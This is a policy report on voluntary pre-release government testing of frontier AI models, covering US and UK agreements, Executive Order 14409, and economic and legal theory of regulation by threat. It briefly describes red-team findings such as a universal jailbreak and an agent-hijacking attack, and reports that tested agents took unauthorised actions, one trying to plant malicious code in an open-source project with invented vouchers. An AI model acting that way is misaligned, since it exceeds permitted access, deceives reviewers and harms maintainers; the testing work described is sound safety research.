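# Voluntary Government Testing of Frontier AI Models: How Long the Agreements Last and How They Can Be Abused

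## What the testing agreements are and what they require

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since August 2024, a few companies that build these models have let government specialists test them before release, mainly to find ways a model could help someone break into computer systems or make biological or chemical weapons. No statute in the United States or Britain requires companies to provide this access, so they do it under voluntary testing agreements.

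Two government bodies do most of the testing. The American one began within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and has had three names: the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), although most of the developers concerned are American.

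Testing agreements not backed by a statute are quick to set up and easy to change, but they are also easy to drop and leave officials and companies some room to use them for purposes that have little to do with safety. How much these weaknesses matter, and whether a statute would fix them, depends first on what the agreements contain.

### What a tester does with an unreleased model

Companies train the models they sell to refuse certain requests, and they often add classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor conversations and block the ones that look dangerous. Government testers try to find out what a model could do for a malicious user without these safeguards, and how much effort it takes to get past them. An ordinary customer would struggle to learn either, because a refusal from the finished product reveals little about what the model could do without safeguards. The AI Security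 Institute says the testing is meant to help governments understand the risks and help developers secure their systems.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave testers: versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, early prototypes of its classifiers, internal documents on how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses, and the live scores that the classifiers gave to each exchange. With several versions, testers can develop an attack against the unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. They found several methods that got past the early classifiers. One was a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that unlocks many kinds of forbidden answer, and it led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than patch only that exploit.

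*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access to the product and used it to learn how the system was built. The team later attacked the released version and found two security flaws. The testers at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless, but then they combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

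UK AISI's work with OpenAI concerned biological misuse and ran from May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI let the institute read the reasoning of its internal monitoring models and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The institute sent back more than a dozen detailed reports. Real attackers don't get these conditions, as OpenAI pointed out, so some of the flaws would have been much harder to find from outside. This is a reason to give testers such access, since they would find less in the same time without it. OpenAI and Anthropic chose which findings to describe, and had reason to choose ones that ended well. But NIST directed readers to both companies' accounts in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), which suggests that the American testers did not object to them.

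Timing matters because engineers can change a safeguard most easily before anyone depends on it or has begun to exploit it. A later review can still find problems, as Ticong (2026) observed in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, but by then it is too late for the developer to fix them before launch. In the ChatGPT Agent case, early access gave the testers their understanding of the system, but they made the discovery by continuing to probe the released version. Access before release and access after it serve different purposes, and the public terms of the American agreements cover both.

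Testing a model without its safeguards also carries a risk, and the developer has to trust the government to contain the model. In cyber tests reported in August 2026, UK AISI gave AI agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of those actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Ticong. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began to monitor runs as they happened, and could resume most of its work by October 1.

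### The American agreements of 2024 and 2026

On August 29, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The public terms, set out in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, are brief. The institute would receive access to "major new models" from each company before and after their public release. It would also research with each company how to measure capabilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. NIST did not explain what makes a model "major" or how long before release the access would begin.

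A memorandum of understanding is usually a written statement of intent, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described these two memoranda as not legally binding. According to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover all frontier developers. The Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. Its listed tasks still included establishing voluntary agreements with AI developers, according to a summary by SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy.

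The second group of agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, came on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives somewhat fuller terms for these. CAISI may evaluate models before they are publicly available, assess them again after deployment and carry out related research. Developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing may take place in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret knowledge about weapons or hacking that they could not bring into a company's office. Staff from other parts of government may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of agency experts. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

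NIST also announced that it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the administration's policies. A spokesperson told Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic arrangements were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). NIST's stated purpose changed from safety research and risk mitigation in 2024 to national security in 2026, when it listed a clearer government understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the benefits. Tests that show officials what a model can do also let them compare companies' unreleased products, which is useful to a government but commercially sensitive.

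NIST has published only summaries, not the texts of the 2024 memoranda, their renegotiated versions or the three 2026 agreements. Outsiders can therefore know that Microsoft has agreed to testing before release, but not which models the agreement covers, how many days the testers get, who may see the results or how either party can leave. NIST did say that the drafters aimed for "flexibility" so that the parties could respond quickly to advances in AI. Flexible drafting suits a technology that changes every few months, but it usually means fewer fixed promises.

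### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It places no duty on private companies by itself, and a later president can revoke it. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 covers the release of frontier models and addresses only one danger, their ability to attack computer systems. It does not cover biological and chemical risks, which CAISI had been testing for under its own agreements.

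Under section 3(a), officials must build a classified process for measuring hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The phrase "such a determination" could refer to where the threshold lies or to which models have passed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects that one official then sets and applies the standard with no outside check for errors. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the decision belongs to an intelligence service, though one might have expected a civilian body such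 as NIST. NIST's director has only a consulting role, through the Commerce Secretary, and the order never mentions CAISI.

Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework, to be ready within 60 days, through which developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. They could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", subject to protections for confidentiality, intellectual property and security, and could work with the government to choose those partners. A trusted partner is an organisation, such as a power company or a bank, that receives a covered frontier model before its general release so that the organisation can find and repair its own weaknesses before attackers can use the model.

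The 30-day period is a maximum, so a developer that gave the NSA a model for only two days would still meet the order's terms. The period is counted back from the model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before its public release. The order does not specify what happens if the government finds something alarming late in the period.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This disclaimer applies only to section 3. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and section 5(a) preserves the authority that other laws already give the agencies, including any power over developers, whether or not those developers have joined the framework.

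Section 5(c) says that the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, its agencies or its officials. Presidents commonly include such a clause in executive orders. Because of it, a developer whose confidential material leaked could not sue to enforce the protections promised in section 3(b), though it might have a claim under another law or a contract. A company not chosen as a trusted partner could not use the order to demand an explanation, and a member of the public could not use it to force the government to test a model.

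The order included no funding. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model is narrow, or if the review is too short to reveal the risks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finished the framework by early August. The White House did not release it to the public, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

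### Britain's access

UK AISI's access is also voluntary, but the British government has published more of the paperwork, including memoranda with three developers. The most specific is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (December 2025), in which the company agrees to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". It stays active for 36 months. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) is vaguer, listing what cooperation "may include", such as a new programme for sharing technical information. Both are expressly voluntary and not legally binding, as is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (February 2025). Britain's position is also weaker than that of the United States because the companies answer to another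 government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had checked them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It dropped the request in October (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that testing would continue. But Narayan added that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

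### What neither side has to do

No public term in any of these arrangements requires a developer to submit a particular model. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The Cabinet Office responded that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with the company, and Ticong found no sign that either side considered the relationship over. A developer can also choose not to take part. Meta, whose chief executive signed a White House accord on AI that same month, appears in neither of NIST's two announcements.

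A developer that submits a model has not publicly promised to wait for the results. It can release the model on its chosen date even if the tests are unfinished or the testers have reported a serious flaw. NIST says the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements". OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent in a day voluntarily, because a known flaw in a product on sale is bad for business. That motive is probably weaker when the repair is expensive or the danger falls on people who are not customers.

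The public terms require just as little of the government. The testers need not examine every model they receive, and no public term requires them to publish what they find or to warn anyone about it. ABC News reported that the American centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, which broke no known commitment. Under Executive Order 14409, officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the officials. The unpublished texts may contain firmer commitments, most likely about confidentiality, since a company would want some assurance about who will handle an unprotected model before sending it to a government office.

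### Terms for describing such arrangements

Lawyers call norms of this kind soft law because they are meant to guide conduct but no court will enforce them. One example is the White House accord just mentioned, which is separate from the testing agreements. Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed it on September 29, 2026. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and form board committees to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The signatories also wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time, which would mean putting them into a statute passed by a legislature. Ending the arrangement would then take another statute, and courts could enforce any duties it contained.

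Agency guidance is a statement of how an agency interprets the law or plans to act, and it does not formally bind anyone. The AI security guidelines that the Commerce Department told CAISI to write in 2025 are similar, but CAISI, unlike most agencies that issue guidance, has no rules of its own to enforce.

This report calls a testing arrangement durable if its access to models, its independence and its output all hold up when governments, officials or company interests change. A centre that still receives models but no longer publishes anything has kept its access but not its output, and counting signed agreements would not reveal that loss.

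Abuse means using the arrangement for purposes other than safety. An official might punish a company that had criticised the government, or pass a company's secrets to a favoured rival. A company might advertise that the government had tested its model even though the test was brief or the findings were bad. The choice of trusted partners is an obvious opportunity for abuse, because early access to a powerful model is worth money and, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out, there are no public criteria for who gets it. This does not show that anyone has exploited that opportunity, and the secrecy makes it hard to establish whether anyone has.

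Officials can also pressure a company to cooperate. Regulation by threat means getting firms to comply by warning of action against them instead of issuing a rule. Jawboning is a broader term for informal pressure to do what officials have not ordered or could not order. The White House's September request about British testers would count as jawboning if the companies felt they could not safely refuse, which is hard to tell from outside. It is also hard to tell whether pressure led companies to sign the agreements of May 2026. Axios noted that NIST announced them one day after reports that the administration was considering clearance of new models before release. An early draft of Executive Order 14409, whose signing Trump cancelled on May 21, would have made a 90-day review compulsory, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. But the companies had presumably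 been negotiating with CAISI for some time before those reports, so the dates alone cannot show that they signed because of a possible rule.

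## Bargaining theory: why firms volunteer when regulation is threatened

Since the 1990s, economists have studied whether the threat of regulation leads firms to sign voluntary agreements, mostly in environmental policy. Governments had begun signing hundreds of agreements with polluters, even though cutting pollution costs firms money and no law required it. In 1998 the economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli published a bargaining model in which a firm agrees because it expects something worse if it refuses. Much of the later work refines this idea, and a good deal of it applies to AI testing.

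### The model

The model has a regulator and one polluting firm. The regulator proposes a voluntary cut in pollution. If the firm refuses, the legislature may impose a mandatory cut, with a probability that neither side can change. The firm accepts the proposal when

cost of the voluntary burden ≤ probability of a mandate × cost of the mandate.

*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) gives a slightly more general version that also counts the cost of whatever the firm would do anyway if no law passed.

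To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a mandate would cost a firm 100 and has a 30% chance of passing. Refusal then costs the firm 30 on average, so it will accept any voluntary burden up to 30. If an election brings in a legislature less interested in regulation and the chance falls to 10%, the firm will accept only 10. An agreement with a burden of 25 is then no longer worth keeping, although neither the technology nor the danger has changed.

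The regulator also won't accept an agreement unless it is worth at least as much to the public as an attempt to legislate, which may fail and takes effort. Segerson and Miceli (1997) showed in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* that with a single firm, some agreement always satisfies both sides. Fleckinger and Glachant explain that each further unit of pollution control usually costs more than the last and does less good, so both sides prefer a moderate cut that is certain to a gamble between a large cut and none.

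This can leave a wide range of possible agreements. Suppose that cutting pollution by q units costs the firm q², and that each unit cut is worth 20 to the public. The best cut is 10 units, because the last unit then costs as much as it is worth. A law requiring that cut would cost the firm 100 and leave the public with a net gain of 100. If the law has a 30% chance of passing, its expected cost to the firm is 30, so the firm will agree to cut up to about 5.5 units. The regulator does better with any agreed cut between about 1.6 and 5.5 units than by trying to pass the law.

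Bargaining power determines where in this range the agreement falls. The firm cuts 5.5 units if the regulator can make a single final offer, but only 1.6 if the firm can. For AI testing, a comparable range might run from two days with a finished model to a month with several unprotected versions. Both ends of the range rise as the law becomes more likely. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements When Regulatory Capacity Is Weak* (Blackman, Lyon and Sisto, 2006) likewise summarises the 1998 result as showing that the firm cuts more when the threat is stronger.

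### When the agreement is weaker than a law

In this example the regulator gets at most 5.5 units from an agreement, while the law would require 10. If voluntary cuts cost the firm as much per unit as mandatory ones, any agreement it accepts will be weaker than the law, unless the law was certain to pass. But when the law might not pass, the regulator has to compare the agreement with the average result of trying to legislate. A cut of 5.5 units has a net value to the public of about 80, while trying to legislate yields an average of 30.

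A firm may accept the full standard if choosing its own methods makes the standard cheaper to meet. If the full 10 units cost 60 under an agreement and 100 under a law, the firm would agree to all 10 once the chance of a law reached 60%. Segerson and Miceli found that a strong enough threat makes the socially best level possible but does not guarantee it.

The argument so far assumes that the firm keeps its promise. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, drops that assumption because almost no real agreement is legally binding. If the firm breaks its promise, the regulator can only go back to the legislature, where the firm can lobby for a weaker law. The firm therefore keeps its promise only if that costs less than the later law and the lobbying combined, discounted because they come later. If those later costs total 50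 and fall next year, a firm that counts next year's costs at 90% of their value will keep a promise that costs up to 45, while a firm that counts them at 50% will keep one that costs up to 25. A firm that discounts the future heavily may sign just to delay the law, with no intention of complying.

Glachant found that an agreement the regulator could enforce would always do better than the law, since the firm would accept stricter terms to save the cost of lobbying. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, which models a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby, also favours the agreement. Glachant found that an unenforceable agreement does better only if the firm is patient when lobbyists have little influence, because the law would be strict. When lobbyists have a lot of influence, such an agreement does better with an impatient firm, mainly because the law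 would be so poor.

A frontier AI developer is probably closer to the impatient firm. A testing law that takes two years to pass would apply to models that don't exist yet, not to the ones the company is selling now. A company can also technically comply with a testing agreement while giving up little, for example by submitting a model a few days before release.

Firms can also weaken the threat. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator has to work to get a law passed, and the firm moves first. If the firm cleans up a little on its own, a law has less left to achieve, so the regulator tries less hard and the law becomes less likely. The firm can then negotiate an agreement on easier terms. Self-regulation lowers public welfare when such an agreement follows, but raises it when a law is the regulator's only option. These effects depend on the regulator's effort changing the law's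 chances of passing; if effort changes only the law's strictness, self-regulation makes no difference to welfare. The White House accord of September 2026 could reduce the demand for legislation in this way.

### Rewards in place of threats

A government with little to threaten can offer a reward instead. A subsidy that only signatories receive raises the burden a firm will accept by the subsidy's value. In the illustration, when the chance of a mandate falls to 10%, a benefit worth 20 restores the firm's limit to 30. Segerson (1998) observes in *Voluntary vs. Mandatory Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control* that governments have long dealt with diffuse pollution, such as farm runoff, mostly by sharing the cost of voluntary measures. The reward need not be money. Innes and Sam (2008) describe Performance Track, a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that offered members less frequent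 reporting and more flexible air permits.

OpenAI (2025) proposed an arrangement of this kind to the White House science office in March 2025. AI companies would work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", and officials would learn about the models' risks and capabilities. In return, the companies would get relief from state AI laws, easier paths to government contracts, and classified intelligence about threats. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills in the states that year, so the relief could have been very valuable. But OpenAI acknowledged that only Congress could override state laws, so the Commerce Department, which was to run the scheme, could not provide that relief on its own.

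Rewards also create dependence. Government contracts can draw a company into an agreement, but once it has built a business on them, officials can threaten to punish it by taking them away.

### How the same pressure permits abuse

Suppose that officials in the earlier illustration can act against this one firm, by cancelling its contracts, delaying a licence or opening an investigation. If refusal brings a 20% chance of a measure that would cost the firm 200, the expected cost of refusing goes up by 40. Even after the election, when the chance of a mandate has fallen to 10%, the firm will accept burdens up to 50:

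10% × 100 + 20% × 200 = 50.

The testing agreement with a burden of 25 now survives the election. But the firm would also accept further demands with a total burden of up to 25, whether or not they concern safety. Officials could ask it to stop working with another government's testers, drop a lawsuit or keep quiet about a policy it dislikes. The American government took action against one developer, Anthropic, twice in 2026, so companies have reason to think about such action.

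Fleckinger and Glachant's model excludes such demands because it assumes the regulator wants only what is best for the public. In Hansen's *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements* (1997), as Glachant describes it, the firm negotiates with a politically biased regulator, and Hansen could not rule out agreements that raise firms' costs and leave society worse off. In a review of the research, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (2018), Segerson writes that some scholars think voluntary approaches work best with a strong threat behind them, but that threats raise problems that financial incentives do not.

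Officials can also use the pressure that keeps a company in a testing agreement to extract favours unrelated to testing. They cannot do this if they have no way to hurt a company that refuses, but then only the company's own interest keeps it in the agreement when testing becomes inconvenient.

However, some forms of strong threat may be easier to abuse than others. *Voluntary Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson and Wu, 2003) studies a voluntary scheme for diffuse pollution backed by a tax that applies if the scheme misses a goal set in advance. Someone facing that tax knows how to avoid it, and an official who has no say over whether it applies can't demand anything else in exchange for lifting it. When an official decides case by case whom to punish, a company may not know what will satisfy the official. Giving in helps the company only if it ends the threat, so a company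 that expects further demands has a reason to refuse the first one.

### Free-riding

A law usually applies to a whole industry, so any firm benefits when the others do enough to prevent it. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The government wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16, and will tax emissions at $4 a unit if the firms don't meet the target voluntarily. Under the tax, each firm would emit 8 units and earn $64. If both volunteer, each cuts to 8 units and earns $96. If only one volunteers, it has to cut to 6 units and earns $84, while the other still emits 10 units and earns $100. The table gives the profits of firm 1 and firm 2, in that order.

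| | Firm 2 joins | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 joins** | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| **Firm 1 stays out** | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

Each firm does better by staying out if the other joins ($100 versus $96), and by joining if the other stays out ($84 versus $64). So exactly one firm joins. The industry still meets its target, but at a higher total cost, because one firm makes all the cuts. In a larger industry, the firms that volunteer form the smallest group for which volunteering is no worse than paying the tax, so the agreement would collapse if one of them left. With a harder target of 12 units, it is also possible that neither of the two firms joins. Segerson and Miceli likewise found that free-riding can make an agreement less likely.

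Dawson and Segerson's result that the industry still meets its target probably doesn't hold for AI testing. One factory can make up for another's pollution by cutting more of its own, but testing at Anthropic or OpenAI won't reveal what a nonparticipating developer's model can do. Congress might lose interest in a law if most of the large companies participate, even though untested models would still be on sale.

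Whether firms volunteer also depends on the kind of law threatened. Dawson and Segerson's volunteers do extra work because they save so much tax. If the government instead threatened a rule that made each firm do exactly its efficient share, the firms could meet the target voluntarily only if all of them joined. Dawson and Segerson point out that the firms would then gain nothing by volunteering, unless the agreement were cheaper for them than the rule. A testing law would probably look more like that rule than like a tax.

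Free-riding also makes retaliation more attractive to officials. Suppose the firm in the earlier illustration is one of five developers, and its refusal would raise the chance of a law by only 6 percentage points. The threat of a law gives it a reason to accept a burden of 6, not 30, because it faces the rest of the risk whether it signs or not. Retaliation would fall on that firm alone, so it still counts for the full 40. An official who wants every major developer to sign therefore has a reason to threaten them one at a time, and such threats are also the easiest to misuse.

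If the firms negotiate together, a reluctant one can hold back the rest. Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, calls this the "toughest firm principle", meaning that the firm most hostile to environmental control essentially determines the outcome. The US testing centre has instead signed a separate agreement with each company. This should weaken the effect but may not remove it, since a company that learns of a rival's easier terms will probably ask for the same.

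### Threats made by legislatures

*Legislative Threats* (Halfteck, 2006) examines the politicians behind a threatened law, whereas economists often treat the chance of a law as a number in an equation. It covers ten cases in which legislators warned companies, universities or other bodies that they would pass a hostile law unless the target changed its behaviour. Each warning carried an implied promise to drop the law if the target complied. Some warnings were explicit and others implicit, and sometimes the target acted in anticipation. A threat is more credible if the legislator has made a prior commitment, has a reputation for following through, or is angry enough to pass the law anyway.

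Halfteck sees advantages in this because firms know more than legislators about their own business and can adjust faster than a statute can be amended. That speed matters a good deal in AI.

But a threat can also change behaviour without going through the steps that limit legislation. A legislator can make a threat without majority support, and so can obtain something that colleagues would have voted down. The president has no bill to veto, and a court has no statute to review or interpret. Halfteck concludes that legislative threats may be efficient in the short run but do more harm than good in the long run, so legislators should make none. The long-run harm, which in Halfteck's account includes less investment and slower economic growth, is hard to test, but the objection about procedure doesn't depend on it. Halfteck would instead have legislatures pass laws that target outcomes or risks,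 take effect after a delay and can expire under set conditions.

In May 2026 the threat of regulation facing AI developers came mainly from the White House, and its legal basis was shaky. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) considered three statutes the president might use to force companies to submit models for review, and doubted any would work. They still expected companies to volunteer, partly because a voluntary framework was "the one most likely to keep a mandatory one off the table".

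These two positions conflict somewhat, because a rule that courts would strike down is a weak threat. They are consistent if companies feared that Congress might grant the missing authority, or that they would spend a year in court with a release on hold. In the model, companies respond to the cost they expect to bear, and an unlawful order can be costly before a judge blocks it. Halfteck's objection applies more strongly to a president, who can make such a threat without involving any legislator.

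### Other motives, and what the model leaves out

Ball and Frazier also argued that no company wants to be blamed for skipping federal testing shortly before its model helped someone attack a power grid or an election office. Delmas and Terlaak (2017), in *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*, list reputation with customers, lighter regulation, and the chance to develop new skills before competitors do among the reasons firms sign. Brau and Carraro (2011), in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, add technical help from the regulator and information sharing among signatories. Technical help is relevant to AI, since government testers found flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products that the companies wanted to fix.

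Such benefits reduce the net burden of testing, so an agreement depends less on the threat of regulation. If a company gets security advice worth 15 from testing that costs it 25, its net burden is 10, and it will stay even when the chance of a mandate has fallen to 10%. This is perhaps the best reason to expect the agreements to last through a friendly administration. But while a company that values the advice will want thorough tests, one that mainly wants the reputation may be content with a brief test it can publicize.

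Some firms may want to shape a later law rather than prevent one. A company that has spent two years helping officials develop tests will find it easier to comply with a statute built on those tests, and a smaller rival may struggle to afford them. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon contrasts voluntary environmental protection with firms' use of state power to raise their rivals' costs, and finds the sudden turn to voluntary action strange, "if not downright suspicious". If companies hope for such a law, the basic model has their incentives partly backwards, because they would welcome a higher chance of a mandate rather than fear it.

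The model also assumes that both sides know how likely a law is. In practice companies have to guess, and a serious accident could suddenly raise the chance. A weak government may have no credible threat, but Blackman and colleagues found that agreements can still help in some such cases. In their model the agreement gives polluters a period without penalties and allows harsher penalties afterwards, because officials can more easily justify punishing a firm that has broken a well-publicised promise. Publicity itself therefore puts some pressure on AI companies, but only if outsiders know what the companies promised. That is difficult because the terms of the American testing agreements are unpublished.

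The bargaining model describes how much a firm will accept, not how much safety the public gets. Handing over an unprotected AI model may be a heavy burden for a developer and still achieve little if the testers have only a few days or too few staff, while a short meeting about a known weakness might take almost no effort and prevent an attack. Segerson (2013), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection and Resource Management*, concluded from the economic research that voluntary approaches can work in some contexts if governments design them carefully, and probably won't otherwise. Careful design of testing agreements would have to cover testers' time and staffing as well as the pressure on companies to sign.

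## Legal scholarship: the case for and against regulation by threat

Economists study what a threat can get out of a firm, but legal scholars have mostly asked whether officials should make one. An American agency that wants companies to behave differently normally writes a rule or brings a case against one company and decides it on the evidence. Writing a rule usually means publishing a draft, taking public comments ("notice and comment") and defending the result in court. An official who tells a company that a rule is coming unless it changes does neither, and most lawyers who write about such warnings disapprove of them. Tim Wu, a professor at Columbia Law School, wrote the defence of these warnings that the others argue against.

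### Wu's defence

Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, argued that the choice between a rule and a threat should depend on the state of the industry. In a settled industry, an agency can learn how the business works and write a sensible rule. When a technology or business model is new, the facts are unclear and keep changing. A rule based on guesswork may last for years, and nobody knows what the law requires of them while the courts review it. If the agency does nothing, the industry's practices develop without anyone representing the public. The agency can instead make a threat, which is quick and which Wu thought an official could usually withdraw if it turned out to be a mistake.

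In *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, a reply that quotes Wu's essay at length, Brito (2014) explains that Wu defines a threat fairly narrowly. It must warn of agency action over something a company is doing or plans to do. Warning letters, speeches and private meetings can qualify, but reports and guidelines do not. By this definition, the testing agreements of May 2026 were not threats, but the talk of compulsory clearance just before them may have been, if officials meant the companies to hear it.

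One of Wu's examples is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", such as a customer's freedom to use any application. No rule required this. The FCC then opened an investigation into Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. In less than a month, the company had agreed to stop and to pay $15,000, without admitting wrongdoing or that the FCC had any authority over the matter.

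In the other example, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, wrote to retailers it suspected of selling rayon clothes as bamboo. Wu presented the letters as a warning that led to formal action against manufacturers. Brito checked the dates and found that the commission had acted against four manufacturers in August 2009 and didn't write to the 78 retailers until the following January. The letters may still have worked, but they aren't an example of a threat that came before enforcement.

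Wu listed areas in which threats are presumptively abusive, including any threat meant to get around explicit limits that Congress has placed on an agency. He didn't require threats to be public. He called the bamboo warning a "secret letter" and thought private warnings especially useful when an agency doesn't yet know the facts. His argument does, however, imply a time limit. If uncertainty is what excuses an agency from writing a rule, the agency should write the rule or drop the threat once the facts have settled.

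The FCC's threat led to a binding rule six years after Powell's speech. The commission turned his freedoms into a policy statement in 2005 and enforced that statement against Comcast, a much larger company, in 2008. A federal appeals court threw out the action in 2010 because the FCC lacked the power to take it. Later that year, the FCC issued similar rules after notice and comment.

### Brito's objections

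Brito thought Wu's choice between a bad rule and no rule was false, because an agency that lacks facts can gather them. It can hold workshops, open an inquiry, or begin writing a rule and stop if the rule proves unnecessary. The FCC opened such an inquiry in 2007 and could have done so before Powell's speech. The law also allows emergency rules.

The best answer is that an inquiry doesn't stop anything while it is under way. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a recent three-month span in which developers released six AI models, so a year-long inquiry would report on products that people had stopped using. An emergency rule would be fast enough, but an agency can issue one only on a subject that Congress has authorized it to regulate.

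Wu had cited the economist Friedrich Hayek on how little a regulator can know about a changing market. Brito used the same point against Wu, arguing that officials who know too little to write a rule also know too little to decide what to threaten companies about, and that if threats are easy to make, officials will make more of them and more mistakes. Brito doubted that officials would often back down, since withdrawing one threat makes the next somewhat less credible.

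This objection is strong against Powell's speech, which told companies how to run their networks. It is weaker against a request to test a model, because testers ask for access to find out what the model can do. The objection becomes strong again if officials use an early, uncertain result to press a company to delay or redesign a product.

Brito's larger complaint was about the rule of law, by which Hayek meant that government should follow rules it has announced in advance so that people can plan around them. Under a system of threats, companies have to guess what officials want, which Brito compared to a protection racket. Wu's essay had itself ended with a joke that Don Corleone, the mafia boss in *The Godfather*, also did without notice and comment. More seriously, Wu acknowledged that threats are sometimes abused but argued that they can still be worthwhile when officials use them properly.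 Brito answered that nothing in the scheme ensures proper use. Wu had listed abusive kinds of threats, but officials would have to apply that list to themselves.

Brito also described the case of Buckyballs, small magnetic balls that two friends began selling as a desk toy in 2009. Children swallowed them, which drew the attention of the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The company relabelled its boxes with a warning to keep the magnets away from all children, but according to Brito the commission's threats still put it out of business. The example doesn't fully support either side. The magnets were injuring children, and part of the dispute concerned a binding safety standard, so some law already applied. But the company had tried to do what officials wanted and still couldn't satisfy them.

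### Pressure without authority

Lars Noah made a related objection in 1997, in an article on what he called "administrative arm-twisting". As Wu quotes him, Noah thought threats an "intractable problem" because officials with that much discretion are so hard to control. Noah's later work on the Food and Drug Administration, which Brito summarises, shows how a warning that isn't formally binding can leave a company with little choice. The agency sends a letter that alleges a violation and sets a deadline. In some cases it has advised government buyers not to deal with the company until the matter is settled, and the federal government is the country's largest buyer of prescription drugs. If the company sues, the agency argues that the dispute isn't ready for a court because a letter is not a final decision.

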